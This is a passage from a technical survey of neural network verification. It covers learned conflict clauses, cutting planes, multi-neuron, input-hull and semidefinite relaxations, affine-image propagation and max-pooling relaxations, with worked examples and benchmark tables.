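In one MNIST case, Marabou visited 179 states and DeepCDCL visited 17. Over the whole MNIST set, DeepCDCL proved four more properties than Marabou but found six fewer counterexamples. Liu and colleagues explain that once DeepCDCL enters a part of the search tree without counterexamples, it stays there until it finishes the proof, while Marabou's threads explore more widely. DeepCDCL also splits inputs and uses simpler data structures for backtracking, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned clauses.

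*PICID* gets short clauses without solving any further linear programs. When Marabou closes a branch, it already has a Farkas certificate. PICID looks up where each bound that the certificate uses came from:

- If it came from the specification, PICID ignores it.
- If it came from a split, PICID adds the opposite phase to the clause.
- If it came from a lemma, PICID examines the lemma's own certificate in the same way.

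The earlier branch "1 active, 2 inactive" has more than one certificate. One adds a1 + a2 − y = 0 to the equations that link a1 to the inputs when ReLU 1 is active. This uses both phases, so the clause is (not p1 or p2). Another uses only a1 + a2 − y = 0. With a2 = 0 and the lemma a1 ≤ 2, which follows from the input ranges, the left side is at most 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it cannot equal 0. This uses only the split "2 inactive", so the clause is (p2). The length of the clause depends on which certificate the solver finds. PICID also tries to leave out lemmas that are not needed for the contradiction, since each lemma can bring in more phases.

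The next table compares PICID, running without parallel search, with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. Each cell gives the number of properties proven and the number of counterexamples found.

| Benchmark | Problems | Marabou | PICID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82; 40 | 95; 42 |
| Cersyve (64 to 198 neurons) | 20 | 7; 10 | 8; 10 |
| SafeNLP (128 neurons) | 1,080 | 202; 578 | 246; 620 |
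| MNIST (512 or 1,024 neurons) | 540 | 165; 36 | 209; 25 |

On the true properties that all the compared versions solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast on average. Like DeepCDCL, it found fewer counterexamples than Marabou on MNIST. PICID also has a modern SAT solver and a different rule for choosing splits, so the speed-up is not due to the clauses alone. NeuralSAT proved 135 of the ACAS Xu properties on the same kind of machine. PICID cannot yet produce proofs for the bound propagation methods that NeuralSAT relies on, so it does not use them. Its better clauses did not make up for the weaker bounds.

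### Reusing conflicts in the next query

Many tasks involve a series of similar queries on one network. For instance, a program can find the largest safe pixel change for an image by running a verifier repeatedly with different values of ε. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the clauses from earlier queries and load them into a SAT solver for the next query. At each node of the search, the SAT solver checks the current phases against these clauses. It may find a contradiction, which closes the node, or derive further phases.

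A clause remains valid if the new query *refines* the old one, meaning that its allowed inputs and violating outputs are subsets of the old query's. Any counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, so it cannot have a combination of phases already ruled out for the old query.

In the example, the limit of 2.5 gave the clause (p2). The clause is still valid for a limit of 2.7, because every y that reaches 2.7 also reaches 2.5. It is not valid for a limit of 1.5, since the input (0.5, 1) gives y = 1.5 with ReLU 2 inactive. In a search for the largest safe ε, a verifier can therefore reuse conflicts from larger values of ε for smaller ones, but not the reverse. When a verifier splits the input box, it can reuse conflicts found for the whole box in each part.

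Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

| | Largest safe ε, MNIST | Input splitting, spacecraft controller | Explanations, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 491 | 70 |
| Average time without reuse | 315.6 s | 84.1 s | – |
| Average time with reuse | 233.5 s | 43.9 s | – |
| Solved without / with reuse | 160 / 185 | 489 / 491 | – |
| Conflicts recorded per task | 107.4 | 7.9 | 92.1 |
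| Nodes closed or phases forced per task | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The times correspond to speed-ups of 1.35 and 1.92. In the third task, the program looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to determine the network's answer. Reuse reduced its average size only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. Another 930 traffic sign images, which are not in the table, produced no conflicts that a later query could reuse.

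The clauses rarely took effect. Marabou recorded about 13 conflicts on MNIST, and about 40 on the traffic signs, for each time a clause closed a node or forced a phase. One reason is that Elsaleh and colleagues include every split on the path in the clause and don't shorten it. The clauses could still have sped up verification, since forcing a single phase near the top of the tree can save a lot of work. But the new version also keeps the encoded network in memory between queries. If the baseline did not, some of the time saved comes from that rather than from the recorded conflicts.

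### Cuts inside bound propagation

For years, verifiers could use cuts only with linear or mixed-integer solvers, because bound propagation could not handle constraints that link several ReLUs. *Beta-CROWN* had added one multiplier to bound propagation for each split. GCP-CROWN, introduced in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), extends this approach to general linear constraints, including those that contain the phase variables δ.

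The example shows what the multiplier does. For each ReLU, the encoding gives two upper limits, a ≤ 2δ and a ≤ z + 2(1 − δ). Bound propagation can combine them with weights w and 1 − w. With w = 0.5, δ cancels and the result is the triangle's upper edge, a ≤ z/2 + 1. Any larger w leaves a term (4w − 2)δ for each ReLU. Without a cut, each δ could be 1, so this would not improve the bound. With the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 and the multiplier β = 4w − 2, the two terms together add at most β. The bound becomes

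y ≤ 2(1 − w)x1 + 2 ≤ 4 − 2w = 3 − β/2.

The bound falls from 3 to 2 as β rises from 0 to 2. As with β-CROWN, the verifier can stop improving β at any time, because the bound is valid for every β in this range, provided the cuts are valid.

GCP-CROWN obtained its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which limits the size of the networks it can handle. BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, takes them from the closed branches of the verifier's own search. The full path again gives a useless constraint. In the network with ReLU 3, closing "3 active, 1 inactive" gives δ3 + (1 − δ1) ≤ 1. In the other half of the tree, δ3 is 0, so the constraint becomes 1 − δ1 ≤ 1, which is always true.

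BICCOS therefore strengthens the cut by dropping phases. The shorter cut is valid if the remaining phases are still enough to rule out a violation. Without ReLU 3, the cut becomes 1 − δ1 ≤ 0, so δ1 must be 1 in both halves. Like a shorter clause, a shorter cut excludes more assignments. It also excludes more fractional values. According to the paper, BICCOS solves benchmarks that were too large for earlier cut-based methods and outperforms many other VNN-COMP tools. The comparison with VNN-COMP tools is between whole verifiers, so it gives little evidence of how much the cuts contribute.

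### Learning on a GPU

α,β-CROWN includes both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and it won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. NeuralSAT came second of seven tools in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and fourth of 13 in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. Learning is thus compatible with top results, but these verifiers differ in too many other ways for the rankings to show its value.

Clauses are hard to use efficiently on a GPU that bounds thousands of subproblems at once. Unit propagation takes a different sequence of steps in each subproblem, and a clause learned from one comes too late to help the others in the same batch. Cuts are easier to process in batches because all subproblems can use the same cut coefficients. But each subproblem needs its own multiplier for each cut, so 500 cuts and a batch of 1,000 subproblems add 500,000 multipliers to optimise.

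Learning a clause is also less likely to save time when the verifier computes bounds quickly. Xu and colleagues' GPU verifier handled a subproblem about 180 times as fast as the LP-based BaBSR. If a linear program takes roughly as long as one BaBSR subproblem, the 21 linear programs needed to shorten a twenty-phase clause by elastic filtering take as long as bounding almost 4,000 subproblems on the GPU. The clause would have to eliminate at least that many subproblems to save time. Marabou's own steps rely on a simplex solver, so a clause has to eliminate far fewer there, and most of the measured speed-ups come from verifiers built on Marabou.

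## Tighter relaxations that treat inputs or neurons jointly

Splits and cuts work around the looseness of the triangle relaxation. A verifier can also replace the triangles with a tighter relaxation. But a relaxation that encloses each ReLU separately, between a convex function of z below the graph and a concave function of z above it, cannot give a tighter bound than the linear program built from triangles, provided that l and u for every hidden unit are also computed by such programs. Salman and colleagues call this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*. It applies to CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes, and also to networks with other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, or with max-pooling over non-overlapping windows.

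To see how much the barrier matters, Salman and colleagues estimated the *robust error* of several networks. This is the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed change. An attack gives a lower limit, because each success is a real failure. A verifier gives an upper limit, because any image it cannot prove robust might fail. The table covers MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs:

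| Training | ε | Attack | Mixed-integer solver | Linear programs for all units | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The mixed-integer solver was limited to an hour per image and did not always finish, so the first three rows give only a range for the true error. In the second row, solving every linear program exactly lowered the upper limit on the error by about 10 percentage points, but it remained 27 points above the limit proved by the mixed-integer solver. The gap is small only for the last network, which was trained to minimise a bound of this kind. The comparison of attack sizes with proven sizes, described earlier,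 is weaker evidence because it used only ten images from each dataset.

A triangle relaxation is loose partly because it uses only the range of z. It leaves out which inputs produced z and which values the other ReLUs in the layer have at the same time. Verifiers can recover either kind of information.

### One ReLU and all its inputs

In the example network, z1 = x1 + x2 is 0 both at the centre of the input square and at the corner (1, −1). The triangle allows a1 = 1 at both points because it depends only on z1. A relaxation that bounds a1 in terms of x1 and x2 can be tighter. Since x2 is at most 1, a1 = max(x1 + x2, 0) is at most max(x1 + 1, 0), which equals x1 + 1. The same argument works with the inputs exchanged, and for the second ReLU:

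- a1 ≤ min(1 + x1, 1 + x2)
- a2 ≤ min(1 + x1, 1 − x2)

The triangle's upper edge for ReLU 1, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of 1 + x1 and 1 + x2, so the smaller of the two is always at least as tight. Adding a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y ≤ 2, which is the true maximum and tighter than the triangles' bound of 3.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives the complete set of inequalities for one ReLU whose inputs lie in a box. They describe the convex hull of its output together with all its inputs, called the *input hull* here. Suppose that all weights are positive and that input i lies between L_i and U_i. (For a negative weight, the two limits change places.) Let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in a set I are at their lower limits and the others at their upper limits. For every set I and further input h with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0, the hull has the inequality

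a ≤ Σ_{i∈I} w_i · (x_i − L_i) + ℓ(I) · (x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h).

Together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the box, these inequalities define the hull exactly. For ReLU 1, choosing I = {1} and h = 2 gives ℓ(I) = −1 + 1 = 0, so the last term is zero and the inequality becomes a1 ≤ x1 + 1.

A ReLU with d inputs can have as many as ⌈d/2⌉ times "d choose ⌈d/2⌉" of these inequalities. That is two for d = 2 but about 5 × 10^30 for d = 100. A linear program cannot contain them all, but it only needs those that its current solution violates. A simple procedure finds the tightest inequality at any given point:

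1. For each input, compute how far it is along its range, (x_i − L_i)/(U_i − L_i).
2. Starting with the smallest of these fractions, add inputs to I for as long as ℓ(I) stays at 0 or above.
3. The first input that would make ℓ(I) negative is h.

In the false solution x1 = 1, x2 = 0, a1 = 1.5, the fractions are 1 and 0.5. The procedure puts x2 in I and takes x1 as h, which gives a1 ≤ 1 + x2 = 1 and removes the false solution. Sorting n inputs takes on the order of n log n steps, and a refined version takes on the order of n. Because violated inequalities can be found this quickly, an algorithm can optimise over the input hulls of a whole network in polynomial time if the weights are rational.

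The gain over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose z is the sum of n inputs that each range from −1 to 1. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, z and the ReLU's output are both 0. At that point, the triangle allows outputs up to n/2, while the input hull allows only 0 because it is exact at every corner of the box.

Ross Anderson and colleagues had already described the same hull in *Strong Mixed-Integer Programming Formulations for Trained Neural Networks* (2020). Their encoding has one extra variable per ReLU, and allowing that variable to take fractional values gives the input hull instead of the triangle. The later paper removes this variable, which makes the inequalities usable in bound propagation.

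Its propagation method, FastC2V, starts with an ordinary backward pass, then follows the worst corner forward through the linear bounds. For each ReLU, it finds the tightest inequality at that point. If the point violates the inequality, the method replaces the ReLU's upper edge with it. It then repeats the backward pass. On the example network, suppose the worst corner is (1, 1). The first round replaces the edge of ReLU 2 with a2 ≤ 1 − x2. The bound stays at 3, but the worst corner is now (1, −1). A second round replaces the edge of ReLU 1 with a1 ≤ 1 + x2, and the bound falls to 2. A slower method, OptC2V, adds violated inequalities to a linear program in three rounds.

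The experiments used the first 1,000 test images, except those that the network misclassified. Each cell gives the number of images proven robust and the average time per image:

| Method | MNIST, 6 × 100 | MNIST, 9 × 200 | MNIST, large convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160; 0.7 s | 259; 5.6 s | 652; 7.4 s | 359; 2.8 s |
| FastC2V, one update | 279; 8.7 s | 392; 57 s | 691; 16 s | 390; 15 s |
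| Linear programs with triangles | 201; 51 s | 307; 2,825 s | 743; 25 s | 373; 38 s |
| OptC2V | 429; 137 s | 528; 3,451 s | 771; 102 s | 398; 105 s |
| No attack succeeded | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the linear programs with triangles, in much less time, on every network except the large convolutional one. It uses only one upper and one lower line per ReLU, so a single well-chosen inequality from the input hull can help more than the whole triangle. OptC2V verified the most images in this table, but many remain undecided. According to the paper, OptC2V takes about 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the linear programs alone, but the paper's own figures for the large convolutional network show a factor of four.

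### Several ReLUs together

A verifier can also compute the *joint hull*, the convex hull of several ReLUs in the same layer. This helps only if the verifier has constraints that relate their pre-activations to each other. If the only constraints are that z1 and z2 each lie in [−2, 2], every combination of values is allowed, and the joint hull is just the product of the two triangles.

In the example network, z1 + z2 = 2x1 and z1 − z2 = 2x2 also lie in [−2, 2], which limits (z1, z2) to a diamond. The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 cut the diamond into four triangles, on each of which both ReLUs are linear. The hull therefore has to enclose only the corners of these triangles:

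| z1 | z2 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Five points in four dimensions form a body with five sides. Four of the sides are the familiar lower edges a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1, a2 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ z2. The fifth is

a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1,

and it replaces the upper edges of both triangles. It gives y ≤ 2. The same inequality follows from the corners of the input square. The sum a1 + a2 is a convex function of the inputs, and it is 2 at both corners with x1 = 1 and 0 at both corners with x1 = −1, so it cannot rise above x1 + 1 in between.

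Both hulls give y ≤ 2, but the joint hull is tighter. For the output y − x1, whose true maximum is 1, the joint hull gives a bound of exactly 1, while the input hulls still allow 2 at the centre of the square. The triangles also allow 2, so the input hulls are no improvement over the triangles for this output.

The function max(x1, x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1, shows the opposite. A network can compute it as x2 + max(x1 − x2, 0). This network has only one unstable ReLU, so a joint hull of unstable ReLUs reduces to the triangle relaxation, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. The input hull of the same ReLU gives the exact maximum, 1.

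Computing the joint hull of a whole layer takes exponential time, so verifiers work on small groups of neurons. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced kPoly, which computes an exact hull for each group of k ReLUs. Each hull has 2k dimensions, one for each z and each a, which limits the size and number of groups. Even so, kPoly proved about as many images robust as OptC2V did (441 against 429 on the 6 × 100 network, and 506 against 528 on the 9 × 200 network).

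Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replaced the exact computation with an approximate one, which let them handle up to a hundred times as many groups. Their verifier works in four steps:

1. *Choose the groups.* A layer with 100 unstable ReLUs has 161,700 possible groups of three, too many to use. PRIMA divides the layer into larger sets and picks groups of typically three to five ReLUs within each set. It limits how many members two groups may share.
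2. *Bound the pre-activations of each group.* PRIMA computes limits on every sum of the z values with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. That gives 8 inequalities for two ReLUs, 26 for three and 242 for five. For the example network, these inequalities give exactly the diamond.
3. *Compute the hull.* PRIMA splits the region by the signs of the z values, uses linear bounds on the outputs in each part, and joins the parts again. It adds the outputs one at a time, so it does much of the work in fewer than 2k dimensions.
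4. *Combine the results.* PRIMA adds the inequalities from all groups to one linear program.

Converting a list of corner points into a list of inequalities takes the most computation. PRIMA approximates this conversion in polynomial time. The result may be somewhat larger than the true hull but always contains it, so the verifier stays sound.

Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA proved up to 14% more images robust than earlier methods on ReLU networks. It also handled an autonomous-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons in a few minutes. They describe PRIMA only as competitive with a GPU verifier that used branch and bound.

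### Semidefinite relaxations

Quadratic constraints can link all the neurons at once. The ReLU's graph is exactly the set of points with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. A *semidefinite relaxation* replaces each product of two variables, such as a1 · x2, with a new variable and arranges these new variables in a matrix. It requires the matrix to be *positive semidefinite* instead of requiring each entry to equal the product it represents. This means that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables, when computed from the matrix entries, is at least 0.

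This is enough to prove the property of the example network. Adding the equations a1² = a1·z1 and a2² = a2·z2, and writing y for a1 + a2 and d for a1 − a2, gives

(y − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

Since (d − x2)² cannot be negative, y − x1 is at most √2, so y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This proves the limit of 2.5 without any splits, although the bound is looser than the bound of 2 from either hull.

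The method scales badly because the matrix has an entry for every pair of variables. Chiu and colleagues note that the heavy computation also prevents verifiers from using the same relaxation to bound the hidden units. Verifiers must take those bounds from a weaker method, which makes semidefinite relaxations less effective on deep networks.

### Functions that triangles cannot bound exactly

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proved that the 1.5 for max(x1, x2) comes from a limit of the triangle relaxation, not from a poor choice among the many networks that compute this function. The paper calls a relaxation *precise* for a network if it gives the exact minimum and maximum of the output on every box of inputs. No finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has a precise triangle relaxation. The same holds for every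 looser relaxation that treats ReLUs separately.

A finite network has finitely many linear regions, so somewhere on the line x1 = x2 there is a small square in which ReLUs change phase only on that line. Within this square, Baader and colleagues can replace the whole network, however deep, with a linear function plus a single ReLU of x1 − x2, without loosening the triangle relaxation. The only network of this form that computes max(x1, x2) is x2 + max(x1 − x2, 0), and its triangle relaxation gives an upper bound that is too high.

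This is surprising because the exact range of the maximum on a box is easy to compute. The function never decreases when an input grows, so evaluating it at two corners is enough.

Results are more favourable for continuous piecewise linear functions of one input. If the function only rises or only falls, it can be computed by a network for which even interval arithmetic is precise. If the function is convex, triangles can be precise, but interval arithmetic fails for some convex functions, including |x|. Baader and colleagues leave open whether triangles can be precise for every such function of one input. A joint hull of all the ReLUs in a layer can be precise for all of them, using a network with a single hidden layer.

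The impossibility result applies only to exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function and any positive error, some network approximates the function closely enough for interval arithmetic to give the function's range to within that error. The theorem does not guarantee that such a network is small or that training would find it.

### The limits of joint relaxations

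Joint hulls are also subject to the barrier, even with unlimited computing time. The error can be arbitrarily large even for the *layer-by-layer hull*, which is the exact convex hull of each whole layer. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that networks with arbitrarily large error exist for any convex input region bounded by linear inequalities.

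The problem arises even in a network with one input x between −1 and 1. Let u1 = max(x, 0) and u2 = max(−x, 0). One of these is always 0, so the point (u1, u2) lies on one of two line segments that meet at the origin. The convex hull of these segments is a triangle that also contains (0.5, 0.5). If the later layers compute |u1 − 0.5| + |u2 − 0.5|, the true minimum is 0.5, but the relaxation allows 0. Multiplying the output by 1,000 raises the error from 0.5 to 500.

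A relaxation that covers several consecutive layers would solve this case. But a network can have extra layers between the two parts that only copy u1 and u2, so that no group of layers the relaxation covers includes both parts. The paper proves that such a network exists for a relaxation that covers any fixed fraction of the layers below 1. Covering all the layers at once would give exact bounds, but computing that hull amounts to solving the original problem.

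The paper also proves that any network can be rewritten, for a fixed input region, as a network that computes the same function on that region and for which the layer-by-layer hull gives exact bounds. The proof adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum over the region. Building these layers requires knowing the bounds that verification is meant to compute, so the construction has no direct practical use.

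The paper contrasts this result with the impossibility theorem for triangles, but the two have different conditions. Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box, while the positive result fixes the input region first. With a fixed region, clipping also works for much weaker relaxations. If the last layers compute

M − max(M − m − max(y − m, 0), 0),

interval arithmetic always returns the range from m to M, however loose the bounds on y were. For the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1, these layers correct the triangle's 1.5 to 1. On the smaller square from 0 to 0.5, they no longer help, and the triangle gives 0.75 instead of 0.5.

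Joint treatment still has an advantage for the function max(x1, x2). When the function is written as x2 + max(x1 − x2, 0), the input hull of the ReLU gives exact bounds on every box, whereas triangle relaxations cannot do this for any network that computes the function. The paper extends this result to the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1 by taking the maximum of two values at a time.

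In the worst case over all splitting orders, branch and bound provably needs no more subproblems with the layer-by-layer hull than with a relaxation that treats ReLUs separately. For some networks, this worst-case number is exponentially smaller than with DeepPoly. In the example network, the possible pairs (a1, a2) already form a convex set, so the hull is exact and the verifier needs no splits.

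The theorem assumes that a verifier without joint hulls splits until every ReLU is stable, which would take four subproblems on the example. Real verifiers stop as soon as the bound meets the property's limit, so they need only three. The theorem also counts subproblems rather than running time, and computing the layer-by-layer hull takes far too much computation for a large network.

The paper cites its result as a reason to use joint relaxations inside branch and bound. It states that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations, but its reference list includes an exception, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), by Ferrari and colleagues.

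### Affine-image propagation

Joint treatment matters most when the specification limits the Euclidean size of a change. Suppose the inputs of the example network lie in the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1 instead of a square. The true maximum of y is still 2. Each z now ranges from −√2 to √2, and the triangle relaxations give y ≤ x1 + √2, so their upper bound on y is about 2.41. However, the possible pairs (z1, z2) also form a disc, which does not reach the corners of the box defined by the two ranges. On this disc, a1 + a2 never exceeds (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1, so y is at most 2.

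SDP-CROWN, an earlier method that Chiu and others published in 2025, uses this idea within bound propagation. It derives linear bounds for a whole layer from a semidefinite relaxation over a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. This fits the example because its weights turn one disc into another, but most weight matrices produce a tilted ellipsoid. If z1 and z2 are nearly equal for every input, the true set is a thin ellipse along the diagonal. The smallest axis-aligned ellipse around it is almost a full disc and contains many points that no input produces.

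*Affine-image propagation*, the 2026 method of Chiu and colleagues, avoids this enlargement by using the weights W to describe the pre-activations as all values Wx + b with x in an ellipsoid, in addition to the interval limits. This set is exact for the first layer. For later layers, the only added error comes from the set that encloses the previous layer's outputs. The method also optimises the slopes of the linear bounds, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN and improves only the constant.

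Proving a bound over such a set normally requires a large matrix to be positive semidefinite. Chiu and colleagues use a stronger condition that is easier to check. After a rescaling that the method also optimises, each diagonal entry must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any choice that meets this condition gives a sound bound. In convolutional layers most entries are 0, so a GPU can evaluate the condition without building the full matrix.

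The next table shows the share of images proven robust and the average time. The methods that split had a limit of 150 seconds. The last column gives the share of images on which an attack failed.

| Network and training | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image, no splits | Affine-image with splits | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 29.5%; 109 s | 42%; 8 s | 69%; 10 s | 86.5%; 27 s | 98% |
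| MNIST, adversarial | 2.5%; 147 s | 33%; 8 s | 90.5%; 4 s | 96.5%; 7 s | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 24%; 105 s | 34.5%; 7 s | 51.5%; 21 s | 61.5%; 40 s | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 12.5%; 122 s | 9%; 8 s | 39.5%; 25 s | 49%; 49 s | 63.5% |

The method was designed for these networks. On others, whose training limits how much a change in the input can change the output, SDP-CROWN was already accurate, and the new method without splits proved only 2 to 11.5 percentage points more.

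### Tighter bounds or more splits

A tighter bound speeds up branch and bound only if it saves enough subproblems to make up for the extra time spent on each one. In a balanced tree, closing every branch one split earlier halves the number of subproblems, so a bound that takes four times as long has to save at least two splits on each path. An LP-based method has to save far more to match propagation on a GPU. The 180-fold difference in speed between Xu and colleagues' verifier and BaBSR corresponds to seven or eight splits per path.

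For specifications that limit the change to each pixel, the evidence mostly favours fast bounds and many splits. For example, β-CROWN clearly outperformed a semidefinite method in Wang and colleagues' MNIST test. The comparisons for OptC2V and FastC2V do not settle the question because they included no branch-and-bound verifier.

For Euclidean changes, tighter bounds clearly worked better than more splits in the results of Chiu and colleagues. On the ordinarily trained MNIST network, their method without splits proved more than twice as many images robust as β-CROWN did, in less than a tenth of the time. More splits probably help less here because fixing a phase only cuts the box of z values along one axis, leaving a smaller box. Adding cuts that link several ReLUs made little difference, as BICCOS proved at most 1.5 percentage points more images robust than β-CROWN on any of the 14 networks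 in the study.

Adding splitting to affine-image propagation raised the share proven by 6 to 17.5 points on the four networks in the table. To keep the subproblems fast to solve, Chiu and colleagues compute the slowest part of the bound only once per problem. They optimise the multipliers for the affine image before the first split and reuse them throughout the search.

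## Max-pooling and other layer types

Many image classifiers contain max-pooling units as well as ReLUs. A max-pooling unit has no weights and outputs the largest of its inputs, d = max(c1, …, ck). This keeps the strongest signal from a small patch of the image. Reluplex, as Katz and colleagues first described it, handled only linear units and ReLUs. Ehlers designed Planet to handle max-pooling units directly, without replacing them with many more ReLUs.

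### The phases of a max-pooling unit

A max-pooling unit has one phase per input. In phase i, the output d equals the input ci, and no other input is larger. If several inputs tie for the largest value, any of their phases is valid. Once a verifier has fixed the phase, the unit is linear. Assigning a phase to every unit therefore still leaves a linear program, and a search over phases remains complete.

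Splitting on a ReLU creates two subproblems, but splitting on a max-pooling unit with k inputs can create k. Ehlers gives the SAT solver one variable for each input of the unit. One clause requires at least one of these variables to be true, and a clause for each pair of variables prevents both from being true. A unit with four inputs therefore needs 7 clauses, and one with sixteen needs 121.

The SAT solver still sets one variable at a time to true or false. If it sets the variable for ci to true, Planet adds d = ci to the linear program. The relaxation already contains d ≥ cj for every other input, so ci must then be the largest. If the solver sets the variable to false, Planet adds nothing. False only means that some other input is at least as large as ci, and with three or more inputs, this is an "or" that a linear program cannot express.

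Bounds can rule out some phases of a max-pooling unit before the search starts. If the upper bound of one input is below the lower bound of another, the unit never copies the first. During the search, fixing the phases of other units can rule out more. In Ehlers's example with two ReLUs, making the first inactive forces the max-pooling unit to copy the second, and Planet records this as the clause ("first ReLU active" or "the unit copies the second").

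A verifier that supports only ReLUs can rewrite the unit, since

max(c1, c2) = c1 + max(c2 − c1, 0).

A max-pooling unit with k inputs can be rewritten as a balanced binary tree of k − 1 pairwise comparisons, each using one ReLU. Sixteen inputs require fifteen ReLUs, but a search does not have to split on all of them. If it starts with the final comparison and works backward, each split halves the set of inputs that could be the largest, so four splits fix the unit's phase. The drawback is that the ReLUs' triangle relaxations can together be looser than necessary for the pooling unit.

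### Three relaxations compared

Ehlers relaxes the pooling unit with these constraints:

- d ≥ ci for every i
- d ≤ Σci − Σli + max li

Here li is the lower bound of ci. To see why the upper limit holds, suppose the unit outputs cj. The other inputs add up to at least Σli − lj, and lj is at most max li. Therefore Σci is at least cj + Σli − max li, which is the second constraint.

Ehlers calls these the tightest possible linear constraints. That is true only for a verifier that ignores the inputs' upper bounds. Suppose that c1 lies in [0, 1] and c2 in [0, 2]. Ehlers's upper limit is then d ≤ c1 + c2. The convex hull has one more upper face:

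d ≤ min(c1 + c2, 1 + c2/2).

Each of the two expressions equals the true maximum at three of the box's four corners, and their pointwise minimum equals it at all four. Since the maximum is a convex function, no concave upper bound can be lower than this minimum.

In the rewritten version, the ReLU has the input c2 − c1, which lies in [−1, 2]. The upper edge of its triangle gives

d ≤ c1 + (2/3)(c2 − c1 + 1) = (c1 + 2c2 + 2)/3.

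Swapping c1 and c2 in the rewriting leads to the same limit. So does the mixed-integer encoding with one variable δ per input, once a solver drops the whole-number requirement. The next table compares the largest d that each relaxation allows:

| c1, c2 | True d | Convex hull | Ehlers | Rewriting with a triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
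| 1, 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 | 5/3 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7/3 |

Neither of the two looser relaxations is always better than the other. The rewriting is the loosest at (0, 0), where the other two are exact, while Ehlers's limit is the loosest when both inputs are large. A verifier that also uses the range of d can cap every entry at 2, but all these limits combined would still allow 5/3 at (1, 1). Applying the input hull from the previous section to the rewritten ReLU removes the remaining error and gives exactly the convex hull of the two-input maximum.

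The example network shows how much the upper bounds can matter. Its output is the largest of four linear functions, one for each phase assignment:

y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2x1).

If a verifier treats this as a single pooling unit with four inputs, the lower bounds are 0, −2, −2 and −2, and Ehlers's limit becomes y ≤ 4x1 + 6, whose right-hand side can reach 10. But none of the four inputs can exceed 2, so interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2 and proves the property without splits. With ReLUs, interval arithmetic gave y ≤ 4. Rewriting a sum of n ReLUs as a single pooling unit can require 2^n inputs, so this is not a general shortcut.

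### Choosing one line above and one below

Bound propagation replaces each unit with one linear function above it and one below. Since d ≥ ci, a verifier can use any single input or any weighted average of the inputs as the lower function. The upper function is harder to choose. In the example with c1 and c2, the upper functions c1 + c2, 1 + c2/2 and (c1 + 2c2 + 2)/3 are all valid.

Early tools used loose linear bounds for max-pooling. In *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced Ti-Lin, which uses bounds they call *neuron-wise tightest*. These minimise the volume between the linear function and the true maximum over the box of inputs. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, so the best upper bound is one with the lowest possible value there. On 13 kinds of network with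 max-pooling, Ti-Lin proved robustness for input changes up to 43% larger than DeepPoly did. The abstract gives its largest gain over another tool, CNN-Cert, as 253.54%, but the introduction gives 235.54%.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced this criterion in a later method, MaxLin. Let ci be the input with the highest upper bound, ui, and let uj be the second-highest upper bound. If li ≥ uj, then ci is always the largest and d = ci. Otherwise, MaxLin uses

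d ≤ uj + (ui − uj)(ci − li)/(ui − li).

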